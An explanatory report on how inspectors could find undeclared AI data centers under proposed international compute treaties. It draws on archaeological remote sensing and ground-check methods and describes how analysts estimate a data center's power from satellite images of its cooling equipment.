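# Finding undeclared AI data centers by remote screening and ground checks

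## The problem of undeclared AI data centers and the two-stage search

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house computer chips for developing and running artificial intelligence, along with the power supply and cooling the chips need. Developers of the most capable systems run thousands of these chips together for months. The chips are also expensive and specialized and must be housed somewhere, which makes them convenient to regulate. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would cap or monitor large-scale computing, mostly because they fear that AI will become dangerous before anyone knows how to control it. Countries that joined would report their large AI sites and let inspectors check what runs there. An undeclared facility is a site with AI chips that a country has not reported, even though such an agreement requires it to. Looking for one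 resembles a problem archaeologists have long worked on, in which they search a large area for a few targets using a cheap but error-prone survey from above and expensive checks on the ground.

### Why inspecting the declared sites is not enough

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can check on everyone else, because one-sided restraint could leave them behind. It divides verification, which means checking that all parties follow an agreement's rules, into two jobs: confirming that AI chips are used as their owners declare, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The second job includes showing that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

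A careful cheat would violate the agreement wherever inspectors are weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 20% of hidden sites, the cheat would build a hidden site, and the high detection rate at declared sites would not affect the outcome. Baker and colleagues add that this reasoning leaves out a cheat who commits small violations in several places at once.

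In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They think large secret government facilities probably do not exist today, though that could change as governments come to see AI as strategically decisive. Enough chips to fill one may well be available. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a reasonable effort to trace their owners. Most of those presumably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has listed.

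Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips matter even if new production soon makes them a small fraction of the world's total, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. That seems right for any agreement with a fixed limit, since a stock large enough to break the agreement is still large enough after the rest of the world has bought ten times as many chips. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, searchers would only have to find the stock that existed when the agreement began.

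### No such agreement is in force

As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI computing. The closest arrangement is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the United States and China agreed to after a summit in September, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but contain nothing about counting or capping chips. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the dialogue had begun.

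Proposals have come faster than government action. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined US legislation that would slow the most advanced AI development. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, but in December he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). A 2026 report from IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures before anyone needs them.

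Hidden sites would be a problem even under a much weaker agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a US-China agreement that sets no cap. Each side would only declare its largest training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) in advance and accept monitoring of them. The purpose is to give the other side warning, which it would not get if a run took place at a site it didn't know about.

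### Chips, clusters and power

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for the arithmetic that AI systems need. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most familiar kind. A cluster is a set of AI chips that can work on one task. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or share a workload over a network.

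Chips differ widely in speed, so people who write about limits express computing capacity in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data center chip that performs 989 trillion (roughly 10¹⁵) floating-point operations per second at a standard precision. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Researchers measure the total work in a training run in FLOP and the speed of a cluster in FLOP per second.

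Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for electricity come to about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a little less than the average draw of an American home:

- 100 H100-equivalents draw about 100 kilowatts.
- 10,000 draw about 10 megawatts.
- 100,000 draw about 100 megawatts, as much as a small city's homes.

The conversion is approximate and will change over time. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a site of a given computing capacity will tend to need less power and space as its owner replaces the hardware.

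### How small a site must searchers find?

Which data centers count as undeclared depends almost entirely on the threshold an agreement sets. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with a very low one. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. Three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would exceed that threshold. They chose 16 partly because few private individuals own that much hardware, which cost around $500,000 in 2025.

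Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in other proposals. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, would each require a license for clusters above a certain speed and prohibit clusters above 100 times that speed. A 2025 proposal for a global "pause button", by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would limit the size of training runs but gives no limit for clusters. The cluster limits below are in H100-equivalents, converted from FLOP per second where necessary.

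| Proposal | Declare or license clusters above | Prohibit clusters above | Prohibit training runs above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | no separate limit | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | about 100 | about 10,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | about 1,000 | about 100,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | none given | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column matters more for a search than it may appear to, because it determines how large a hidden site has to be before it can do forbidden work in a reasonable time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The same arithmetic extends to larger sites:

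| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months |

(Large clusters lose some speed to coordination, so the times in the lower rows are optimistic.)

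A hidden site with 100 chips could break the 10²⁴ limit in four months. Breaking the 10²⁷ limit in the same time would take 100,000 chips, so searchers under the two agreements would be looking for sites that differ a thousandfold in size. Scher and colleagues think that sites of 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites of 10,000 probably are too, that 1,000 is unclear, and that below 100 the search may become quite difficult. These are judgments rather than measurements, but if they are even roughly right, a search from above could provide most of the detection needed for Aguirre's 10²⁷ agreement and rather little of it for Scher and colleagues' 10²⁴ agreement. If a site is deliberately concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think searchers could rule out its existence even in the range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

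A search for smaller data centers also has to rule out more legitimate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Those figures leave out hospitals, cold stores and other buildings that draw as much power as a small data center.

The main reason to choose a low limit is that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system takes, and the amount keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, searchers who began by looking for sites of 10,000 chips would need to find sites of about 120 chips four years later. Their draft therefore also restricts AI research to slow the decline. It leaves the smallest clusters largely to each country's own authorities, who can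 demand sales records and question technicians.

Negotiators could instead limit an agreement to data centers large enough for the search to find. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty took roughly this approach. As Daley recounts, it left out underground explosions, which required intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version for AI, in which countries declare their largest sites first and smaller ones later, but acknowledge that this would give countries longer to hide their chips.

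### Screening first, confirmation second

Airport security is a familiar two-stage search. Suppose 10,000 bags go through the X-ray machine in a day and ten of them contain a knife. The operator picks out 209 bags to open. Nine contain knives, and the other 200 contain umbrellas, chargers and other harmless things that looked suspicious on the screen.

The X-ray is the screening stage, which examines everything quickly and produces a list of candidates. Opening the flagged bags is the confirmation stage. The 200 harmless bags are false alarms, and the one knife that got through is a miss. Sensitivity is the share of knives that the screening caught, here nine out of ten. The base rate is the share of all bags that contained a knife, here one in a thousand. Precision is the share of opened bags that contained a knife, here about 4%.

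That last figure surprises most people, because the operator was wrong about just 2% of the harmless bags. But there were 9,990 harmless bags, so that 2% produced about 200 false alarms, far more than the correct ones. Searching a country for a handful of hidden data centers poses the same difficulty, probably with a lower base rate.

Archaeologists accept this tradeoff when they scan a landscape from the air and then walk or dig only the promising spots. Their second stage is limited by labor and money, but between rival states it is limited by access. Satellites need no permission, while a visit requires consent and may expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. In early 1963, Daley writes, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven, and the negotiations for a complete test ban failed. With a quota that small, a list of 209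 candidates is nearly useless, however easily a satellite produced it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to sturdier methods such as whistleblower programs and national intelligence work, which is a reason to expect only modest results from screening alone.

The airport example also shows where the comparison with archaeology may fail. Nobody is hiding a forgotten penknife or a buried Roman wall from the search, but a smuggler plans around the X-ray machine. Some of the archaeological method still applies to a target that is deliberately hidden. The arithmetic of false alarms is the same for any rare target, and screening quickly before checking closely still saves effort. Sensitivity is harder to estimate. An archaeologist can test a method on known sites and assume that the unknown ones are broadly similar, but a government hiding a data center may have chosen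 its location and design because the known method would miss them. Searching again a year later helps find a wall, which will still be there, but may not help find chips that fit on a truck. A hidden data center is easier to detect than a ruin in one respect, because it has to draw power and get rid of heat for as long as it runs.

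## How archaeologists find sites from the air and check them on the ground

Archaeologists look from the air for the effects of a buried site on the soil, plants and ground surface above it. These effects are usually faint, and some last only a few weeks a year. Natural features and modern construction can produce the same shapes, so a shape in an aerial image should only be a reason to visit the place. But the largest surveys count possible sites in the images first and check a sample on the ground later, which makes their figures harder to interpret than they look.

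### Marks in crops and soil

From a low-flying aircraft, archaeologists can see buried ditches and walls as lines, rings and rectangles in the crops above them, which they call crop marks. A ditch that silted up two thousand years ago still holds more water than the ground around it, so in a dry summer the wheat above it keeps growing after the rest of the field has turned yellow. The soil above a buried wall is thin and dries out early, so the crop there stays short and ripens first.

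Crop marks depend on the weather, the crop and the geology. They show up well in cereals on gravel or chalk, which drain quickly, and badly on heavy clay. A site can stay invisible for decades and then appear for two weeks. During the drought of July 2018, two people flying drones near Newgrange in Ireland noticed the outline of a large prehistoric enclosure in one of the most closely studied archaeological landscapes in Europe.

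Soil marks appear on bare ground when a plow cuts into a buried site and brings up dark ditch fill or pale rubble. The color difference is visible from the air until the next crop covers it. Each plowing also destroys a little more of the site.

Satellites add wavelengths that the human eye cannot detect. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light strongly, while thirsty leaves do less of both. A common index of plant health uses the difference:

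vegetation index = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

If a healthy crop reflects 50% of the near-infrared light and 5% of the red, its index is 0.82. A stressed crop that reflects 40% and 10% has an index of 0.60, although the two may look much alike to a person in the field. Water absorbs short-wave infrared light, so damp soil looks darker than dry soil in that band.

The main limit is pixel size. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels 10 meters wide at best, and a three-meter-wide ditch fills less than a third of one. *Climatic & Anthropogenic Hazards to the Nasca World Heritage* (2024) describes a search for ancient desert drawings in Peru in which many were invisible even in satellite images with 60-centimeter pixels but clear in aerial photographs with 10-centimeter pixels. Fieldwork then found more that the aerial photographs had not shown.

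### Lidar and the ground under the trees

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. An aircraft fires pulses downward and a sensor records the echoes:

distance = speed of light × travel time / 2

An echo that arrives a billionth of a second later comes from a surface about 15 centimeters farther away. In a forest, part of a pulse may bounce off the treetops, part off a branch and part off the ground. Software discards the echoes from vegetation and builds a model of the bare ground from the rest. Archaeologists then shade the model as if a low sun were shining on it, or subtract the broad shape of the hills so that only small bumps and hollows remain.

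Few laser pulses get through dense forest to the ground. *Ancient lowland Maya complexity as revealed by airborne laser scanning* (Canuto, Estrada-Belli and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey of the Maya lowlands in Guatemala that used about 33.5 billion pulses. Only 5.2 billion of the 60 billion echoes came from the ground, but that still gave between one and five ground points per square meter, enough for a terrain model with one-meter cells.

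Where ground points are sparse, software has to estimate the surface between them, and small features can disappear. Zeynali, Mandanici and Bitelli (2025), in *A Technical Note on AI-Driven Archaeological Object Detection*, list other problems, including tall grass, fog, and flights made when the trees are in leaf. They add that airborne lidar can cost a hundred times as much as comparable commercial satellite images.

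An aircraft can also fly over an area without collecting enough data to show what is there. Pärssinen, Kalliola and colleagues scanned 4,497 square kilometers by laser in 2024 and, in *Over 20,000 precolonial earthworks in the Southwest Amazonia* (2026), calculated how much of the ground the laser had reached. Depending on the region, 42% to 55% of the ground had too few laser points to show an ordinary earthwork. For the largest earthworks, which have deep ditches and high banks, the figure was 11% to 18%. So for ordinary earthworks, the search covered only about half the area that a map of the flight lines would suggest.

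### Checking on the ground

The cheapest way to check a site is to walk over it. In plowed fields, archaeologists walk parallel lines a few meters apart and pick up pottery, worked flint and building stone, which indicate roughly what lies underneath and how old it is. If the surface evidence is inconclusive, they use instruments, and finally they dig.

| Method | What it measures | Works well for | What it misses |
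| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking the surface | objects and earthworks at ground level | scatters of pottery or stone in plowed soil | remains below plow depth, or under grass and leaves |
| Magnetometry | small local changes in the Earth's magnetic field | hearths, kilns, ditches, pits | walls about as magnetic as the soil; anything close to iron or volcanic rock |
| Electrical resistance | how strongly the soil resists a current | stone walls and floors, damp ditches | features as damp or as dry as the soil around them |
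| Ground-penetrating radar | echoes of radio pulses where the electrical properties of the ground change | walls, floors and hollows, with their depth | most features in wet clay or salty soil |
| Test excavation | the buried layers and objects themselves | age and function | everything outside the trench |

Magnetometry works because topsoil contains more magnetic iron minerals than the subsoil, and fire makes those minerals more magnetic. A ditch full of old topsoil may change the magnetic field by a few nanotesla, against a background of around 50,000. This change is small enough for a wire fence to mask.

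For a resistance survey, archaeologists push metal probes into the ground, pass a current between them and measure the voltage. A stone wall holds little water and resists the current, while a damp ditch conducts it. The contrast changes with the weather and can disappear after a long wet or dry spell, so the same field may give a clear plan one month and nothing another. The survey reaches only about as deep as the spacing between the probes, often half a meter to a meter.

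Archaeologists calculate depth from the time a radar pulse takes to return, as with lidar. But the pulse travels more slowly in soil than in air, and even more slowly in wet soil, so they have to estimate its speed first.

A blank result from one instrument is weak evidence that the ground is empty, because a limestone wall that hardly registers on a magnetometer may stand out in a resistance survey. Teams therefore often use two methods on the same field. Surveys also rarely show how old a feature is. A rectangle could be a Roman building or the foundations of a 1940s army hut, and archaeologists usually have to dig a trench to find out which. Digging destroys the layers it exposes, so they do as little of it as they can.

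### Three searches with ground checks

The Nazca Pampa, a desert plateau in southern Peru, is covered with geoglyphs, drawings that people made some two thousand years ago by clearing or piling up stones. Archaeologists took nearly a century to find 430 figurative ones, which show animals, people and objects. *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs* (Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues, 2024) reported another 303 after six months of fieldwork. The new ones are around 9 meters across, while the famous giant figures average nearly 90 (Thorpe, 2026, *How hundreds of mysterious Nasca lines have been uncovered*).

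The team started with a neural network that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs, and adapted it using the few hundred known geoglyphs. They ran it over aerial photographs of more than 600 square kilometers, according to *Accelerated Discovery of Nasca Geoglyphs Guided by AI* (2024) from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, which took part in the project. Heise online's *AI-assisted survey discovers hundreds of new Nazca geoglyphs* reported that the network flagged 47,410 places. Archaeologists reviewed these on screen and kept 1,309 candidates, about one in 36. Field teams visited about a quarter of the candidates and left 968 for later, according to a 2024 press release from Yamagata University, where Sakai works. That means they visited 341.

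Many of the 303 finds were not among the 341 candidates. According to Good News Network, quoting CNN, the neural network had suggested 178 of the finds, another 66 lay in groups it had flagged, and the archaeologists found the remaining 59 without its help. If each of the 178 matches one candidate, the confirmation rate, meaning the share of ground-checked candidates that turned out to be real, was 52%, rather than the 89% obtained by dividing 303 by 341.

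In Guatemala, Canuto and colleagues had people rather than software examine the terrain models. Archaeologists had been surveying parts of the region on foot for eight decades, and the analysts used their maps to learn what known house platforms and terraces look like in lidar. In 2017, field teams visited seven of the twelve survey blocks. The analysts then reviewed the data again using the teams' findings and identified a total of 61,480 structures. Canuto and colleagues report the field check by area rather than by number of structures. Ground surveys, including some from before the lidar flights, cover 7.7% of the region. Most of the field projects found about 15% more structures than the analysts had marked.

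The method looks much less effective in the Portuguese example, which is also more informative. In *The Synergy between Artificial Intelligence, Remote Sensing, and Archaeological Fieldwork Validation*, Canedo, Hipólito and colleagues (2024) looked for prehistoric burial mounds in Alto Minho, in northern Portugal. They trained an object detector on 276 known mounds and ran it on lidar data, where it marked 3,417 places. Automatic filters discarded those in unlikely locations or with the wrong three-dimensional shape, leaving 648. Four archaeologists examined these on screen, using aerial photographs from several years, and accepted 470.

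Two archaeologists then set out to check 237 of the 470 on the ground. For 87 of these, they either could not reach the site or could not see enough of the ground. They judged 23 of the other 150 to be mounds and 63 to be something else, and could not decide about the remaining 64. Without digging, they were not completely certain of any of the 23.

| Survey | Area searched | Candidates | Checked on the ground | Confirmed |
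| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nazca (Sakai and colleagues) | over 600 km² | 1,309 | about 341 | 178, plus 125 others found along the way |
| Maya lowlands (Canuto and colleagues) | 2,144 km² | 61,480 | about 165 km² | about 15% more structures than in the lidar count |
| Alto Minho (Canedo and colleagues) | 2,220 km² | 470 | 150, of 237 attempted | 23, with 64 undecided |

The confirmation rate in Alto Minho depends on how the undecided cases are counted. Canedo and colleagues use 27%, which leaves them out. The rate is 15% of everything the archaeologists could examine, and it would be 58% if every undecided case were a mound. Each figure is valid, but any one alone would give a poor idea of how well the search had worked.

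### Look-alikes and vanished sites

In 34 of the 63 false alarms in Alto Minho, the "mound" was bedrock close to the surface. All 63 had already passed the experts' check on screen. The experts were looking at images much like the ones the software had used, and in those images a hump of granite and a worn-down burial mound can be practically the same shape. More reviewers would probably not have helped much, but somebody standing on the rock could often settle the question at once. (The archaeologists were 100% confident about 37 of the 63.)

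Modern activity also leaves misleading marks. Field drains and buried pipelines make crop marks, and a ring where cattle stood around a feeder can pass for a prehistoric ditch. Zeynali and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of automated detection in lidar data and identified natural and modern look-alikes as a persistent source of false alarms.

Local knowledge removes some false alarms. After the fieldwork, Canedo and colleagues added a filter that rejected candidates on ground steeper than 17 degrees, where people had rarely built mounds. It removed 11 of the 63 false alarms and none of the confirmed mounds. In Barbanza, a flatter region across the border in Spain, the right cutoff was 12 degrees. Using a filter like this means assuming that unknown sites are in the same kinds of places as known ones, which is reasonable for burial mounds.

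Some sites are also destroyed before archaeologists look for them. Pistola, Orrù and colleagues (2025), in *AI-ming backwards*, studied settlement mounds in the Abu Ghraib district west of Baghdad, where farming, canals and new buildings had completely destroyed 38% of the sites. They retrained their software on images that American CORONA spy satellites took between 1960 and 1972, before most of the damage. In field surveys in 2023 and 2024, archaeologists confirmed four sites that the software had found and conventional methods had missed. Old images also help rule out candidates, because a mound absent from a 1965 photograph is not ancient.

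### Test scores and field results

Papers on automated detection mostly report how well a program performs on a labelled test set, which is a set of images whose right answers the researchers already know. The scores are often high. Zeynali and colleagues reviewed studies with accuracies of 95% for Maya settlements and 96% for burial mounds, and Pistola and colleagues report about 90% for Abu Ghraib.

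The sites in a test set have already been found, so they tend to be clearer than those a search still has to find. They also make up a much larger share of the test set than of a real landscape. Pistola and colleagues built their dataset from 88 images with a mound and 120 without, whereas most of a floodplain is empty ground. When a search covers so many empty places, even a small error rate can make most of its candidates false.

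Canedo and colleagues allow an unusually direct comparison because they ran the same image classifier on validation images and on candidates checked in the field. They trained it to weed out false alarms, using aerial photographs of known mounds and of candidates that experts had rejected on screen. It classified 91% of the validation images correctly. They then ran it on the 75 candidates that the field team had confirmed or ruled out as mounds and that the slope filter had not removed. It classified 49 of these (65%) correctly, accepting all 23 mounds but also half of the 52 false alarms.

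The likely reason is that the classifier was trained on false alarms that experts could recognize from their desks, while the false alarms in the field had fooled those same experts. Anyone who trains a detector on publicly known examples can expect a similar problem, whatever the target.

Together, the two filters raised precision among the settled candidates from 27% to 47%. The 47% is probably also somewhat high, because Canedo and colleagues set the slope limit after they knew which candidates were mounds.

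### Which candidates archaeologists visit

A confirmation rate covers only the candidates that somebody visited. If those were the most promising ones, the rate for the rest of the list will be lower.

The Nazca figures suggest how much the success rate can differ between the candidates checked first and the rest. Field teams confirmed 52% of the candidates they visited in the first season. According to heise online, the researchers expected at least 248 more geoglyphs among the 968 candidates still on the list, or about 26%. The simplest explanation is that the teams, with six months and a limited budget, visited the most promising places first.

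Later fieldwork indicates that the estimate was cautious. In a November 2025 interview with Ávalos in *Peru's Nasca Lines*, Sakai said that surveys in 2023 and 2024 had found 248 new geoglyphs, by coincidence the same number, and that more than 500 or 600 candidates remained (the article gives both figures). The teams had therefore visited roughly another 370 to 470 candidates. The article does not say how many of the 248 were individual suggestions from the network. If the share was the same as in the first season, the confirmation rate in the later seasons was roughly 30% to 40%, well below 52%. The remaining candidates may be weaker still.

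Access causes a similar problem, though its direction is harder to guess. Canedo and colleagues describe the clusters they visited in Alto Minho as randomly selected, but also say that location and access influenced the choice. Even so, they did not examine 87 of the candidates, more than a third. Mounds may survive better in places that are hard to reach, or those places may have more bare rock. The team had little choice but to leave the 87 out of their calculations, and they think that clearing vegetation and doing further surveys could reveal more real mounds.

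In Guatemala, the areas checked on the ground were unevenly spread, and the analysts had learned from maps of some of those same areas. The agreement between the lidar results and the ground checks may therefore partly reflect that training. Anabel Ford and Sherman Horn, who wrote a commentary on the survey, cautioned against replacing fieldwork with lidar, according to Popular Archaeology's *Lidar survey 'compels' revaluation of aspects of ancient Maya society*.

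In principle, a team could easily remedy this by choosing some of its visits at random from the whole list, including candidates it expects to be worthless, and reporting that sample separately. Archaeologists seldom do this, because a day spent confirming that a candidate is worthless produces no discovery. A treaty inspector allowed only a few visits would have even less reason to use one this way.

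### What the searches missed

Archaeologists visit places that screening rejected even less often than they visit weak candidates, so they rarely know how many sites they have missed. In Alto Minho, Canedo and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity because nobody knows how many mounds the region contains. This gap would matter more than a high rate of false alarms in a search meant to establish that nothing is hidden.

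Archaeologists at Nazca found 59 geoglyphs without help from the network, which gives a partial measure of what it missed. These made up 19% of the new finds, so the network found at most 81% of the geoglyphs there, even counting every one in a group it had flagged. The true figure is probably lower, because the field teams spent their time near the candidates and will have overlooked some geoglyphs themselves. In Kowatek's *AI discovers hundreds of ancient Nazca drawings in Peruvian desert*, Karsten Lambers, an archaeologist at Leiden University, warned that the technology tends to find "the low hanging fruits" and that geoglyphs that are harder to find probably remain.

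The 15% increase in Guatemala also gives only an upper limit on the analysts' sensitivity, the share of real structures they found. Suppose analysts marked 100 structures in an area and a field team then counted 115. If all 100 were real, the analysts missed 15 and their sensitivity was 87%. If 10 of the 100 were false alarms, they missed 25 and their sensitivity was 78%. Ground teams can miss features too. Canuto and colleagues note that some large causeways are obvious in lidar but almost impossible to recognize on foot without digging.

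Barbanza allows a better measurement because archaeologists have studied it intensively for thirty years and already know nearly all its sites. It has 152 known burial mounds. The original detector and filters from Alto Minho produced 164 candidates there, but only 49 were known mounds, so the search missed 103 and had a sensitivity of 32%. A few of the other 115 candidates may be unrecorded mounds, which would improve the precision somewhat, but the search would still have missed the same 103. Two new filters from Canedo and colleagues removed 89 false alarms but also 9 real mounds.

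Another option is to search the same ground again with a better sensor. Pärssinen and colleagues had studied the deforested land around Rio Branco, in western Brazil, using high-resolution satellite images. In the areas they later flew over with lidar, they had found 30 earthworks from the satellite images. With lidar they found 156. They had seen fewer than one in five, although they were experienced and had searched open ground systematically for structures that typically cover a third of a hectare or more. They had been especially likely to miss enclosures with banks but no ditches, which barely show in satellite images and turned out to be much more common than anyone had thought. The earlier sample was therefore unrepresentative as well as too small, and a program trained on it would have learned to look for ditches.

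Farther west, Pärssinen and colleagues detected no earthworks in lidar data from about 800 kilometers of flight lines over the uplands between the Purus and Juruá rivers. They suggest that either nobody built any along those lines or the forest was too dense for the laser to map the ground.

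## What an AI data center looks like from above

An AI data center usually needs large outdoor equipment to supply its power and remove its heat. Analysts look mainly for that equipment, because the building itself is often a plain box with a flat, pale roof.

### Electricity in, heat out

A chip moves nothing and stores almost no energy, so practically all the electricity it uses turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents therefore has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a site covers roughly 2,000 square meters, a little more than a quarter of a soccer field. At that size, it gives off about 5,000 watts per square meter, about five times what the midday sun delivers.

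Removing that much heat takes a lot of air or water. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports field measurements around Phoenix showing that fans on air-cooled sites blow out air 8 to 14°C warmer than their surroundings. If the air warms by 10°C, a 10-megawatt site must move about 850 cubic meters of it every second, or the volume of an Olympic swimming pool every three seconds. Evaporating about four liters of water a second would remove the same heat, which is why many large sites use cooling towers. The equipment for either method is hard to fit inside an ordinary building.

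### Cooling units, generators and a substation

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public catalog of large AI data centers, compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how each feature looks to an image analyst and what resolution (the width of ground that one pixel covers) is needed to see it.

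| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared land and new buildings | bare soil, then a large roof | 10 m |
| Cooling towers | clusters of blocks with a few large round fans on top | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chillers | long boxes with a grid of small fans | 50 cm for the boxes, under 30 cm for the fans |
| Backup generators | evenly spaced pale boxes along the building, without fans | 50 cm |
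| Substation | gray lot with steel frames, transformers and thin shadows | 50 cm |

The difference between 50- and 30-centimeter resolution matters because analysts count fans. At 50 centimeters, a cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters across spans 11 pixels, but a chiller fan one meter across spans only two, and a row of chiller fans blurs into a gray stripe.

A warehouse can have the same footprint and the same white roof, but it has trucks and loading bays along its edges where a data center has machinery. Factories are harder to rule out. Many have cooling towers and a substation, though few have enough generators to run the whole plant through a power cut. No single feature is decisive, and some aren't always visible. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors. Epoch AI has found the same in China, where the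 cables coming out of a plain rectangular building may be the only sign of a substation. Water-cooled chillers are also generally indoors. A substation beside a data center may also belong to someone else.

The two organizations differ somewhat in how useful they expect these features to be. Epoch AI uses them to recognize sites in an area it already knows about from a news story or permit. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could pick out even the largest data centers without knowing roughly where they were, because the buildings are generic and vary so much between companies and countries.

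A data center is easiest to notice while it is being built. A project usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, and free images with 10-meter pixels are sharp enough to show the land being cleared. Before the roof goes on, sharper images may also show the floor layout for rows of computer racks. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared the announcement with an image from 18 days earlier that showed unfinished foundations. The metal frames were still nearing completion in August.

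A finished building changes much less than one under construction, but analysts can sometimes tell from an ordinary satellite photograph that it is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites cars at the entrances and colored smears on many of the cooling fans as evidence. The smears appear because many satellites record red, green and blue a fraction of a second apart, and the spinning blades move between recordings.

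### Estimating power from the fans

Since the cooling equipment has to remove nearly all the heat, its size indicates how much power the building can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then estimates the IT power, meaning the power that goes to the computers themselves:

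IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment. Epoch AI calculates a facility's total power by multiplying the IT power by 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

One of its worked examples is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document allows a check, because it lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts:

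144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%. But the convention assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower, and at a larger drop the same flow would remove more heat. So the check confirms that Epoch AI can read the nominal size of the equipment from an image, but not that it can measure how much power the building uses.

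The cooling overhead at a Google site should be between 1 and 1.2, so the formula would give 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power for that one Omaha building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the catalog entry for the site, lists 79 megawatts for each building. Someone with only the image and the formula would therefore have estimated more than twice the catalog figure. One plausible reason is that the towers have plenty of spare capacity for hot days and breakdowns.

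Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 megawatts would usually mean a true value between 71 and 140 megawatts. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's output was between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, since Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. It also acknowledges that a unit's actual capacity can be half or twice the modelled one, depending on how the operator runs it.

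An error of 40% would hardly matter for most treaty purposes. The proposed limits differ by factors of ten or more, and a rough estimate is enough for an inspector deciding whether a site exceeds 1,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Other evidence can also narrow the estimate. For each building at the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power from different sources. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At Colossus, a data center in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI, the range from the cooling equipment was much wider, about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published expected capacity was 300.

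Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first estimated Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook the air-cooled condensers outside for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat per fan. It noticed the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was absurd for a building of that size. An estimate only twice the true figure might have looked reasonable.

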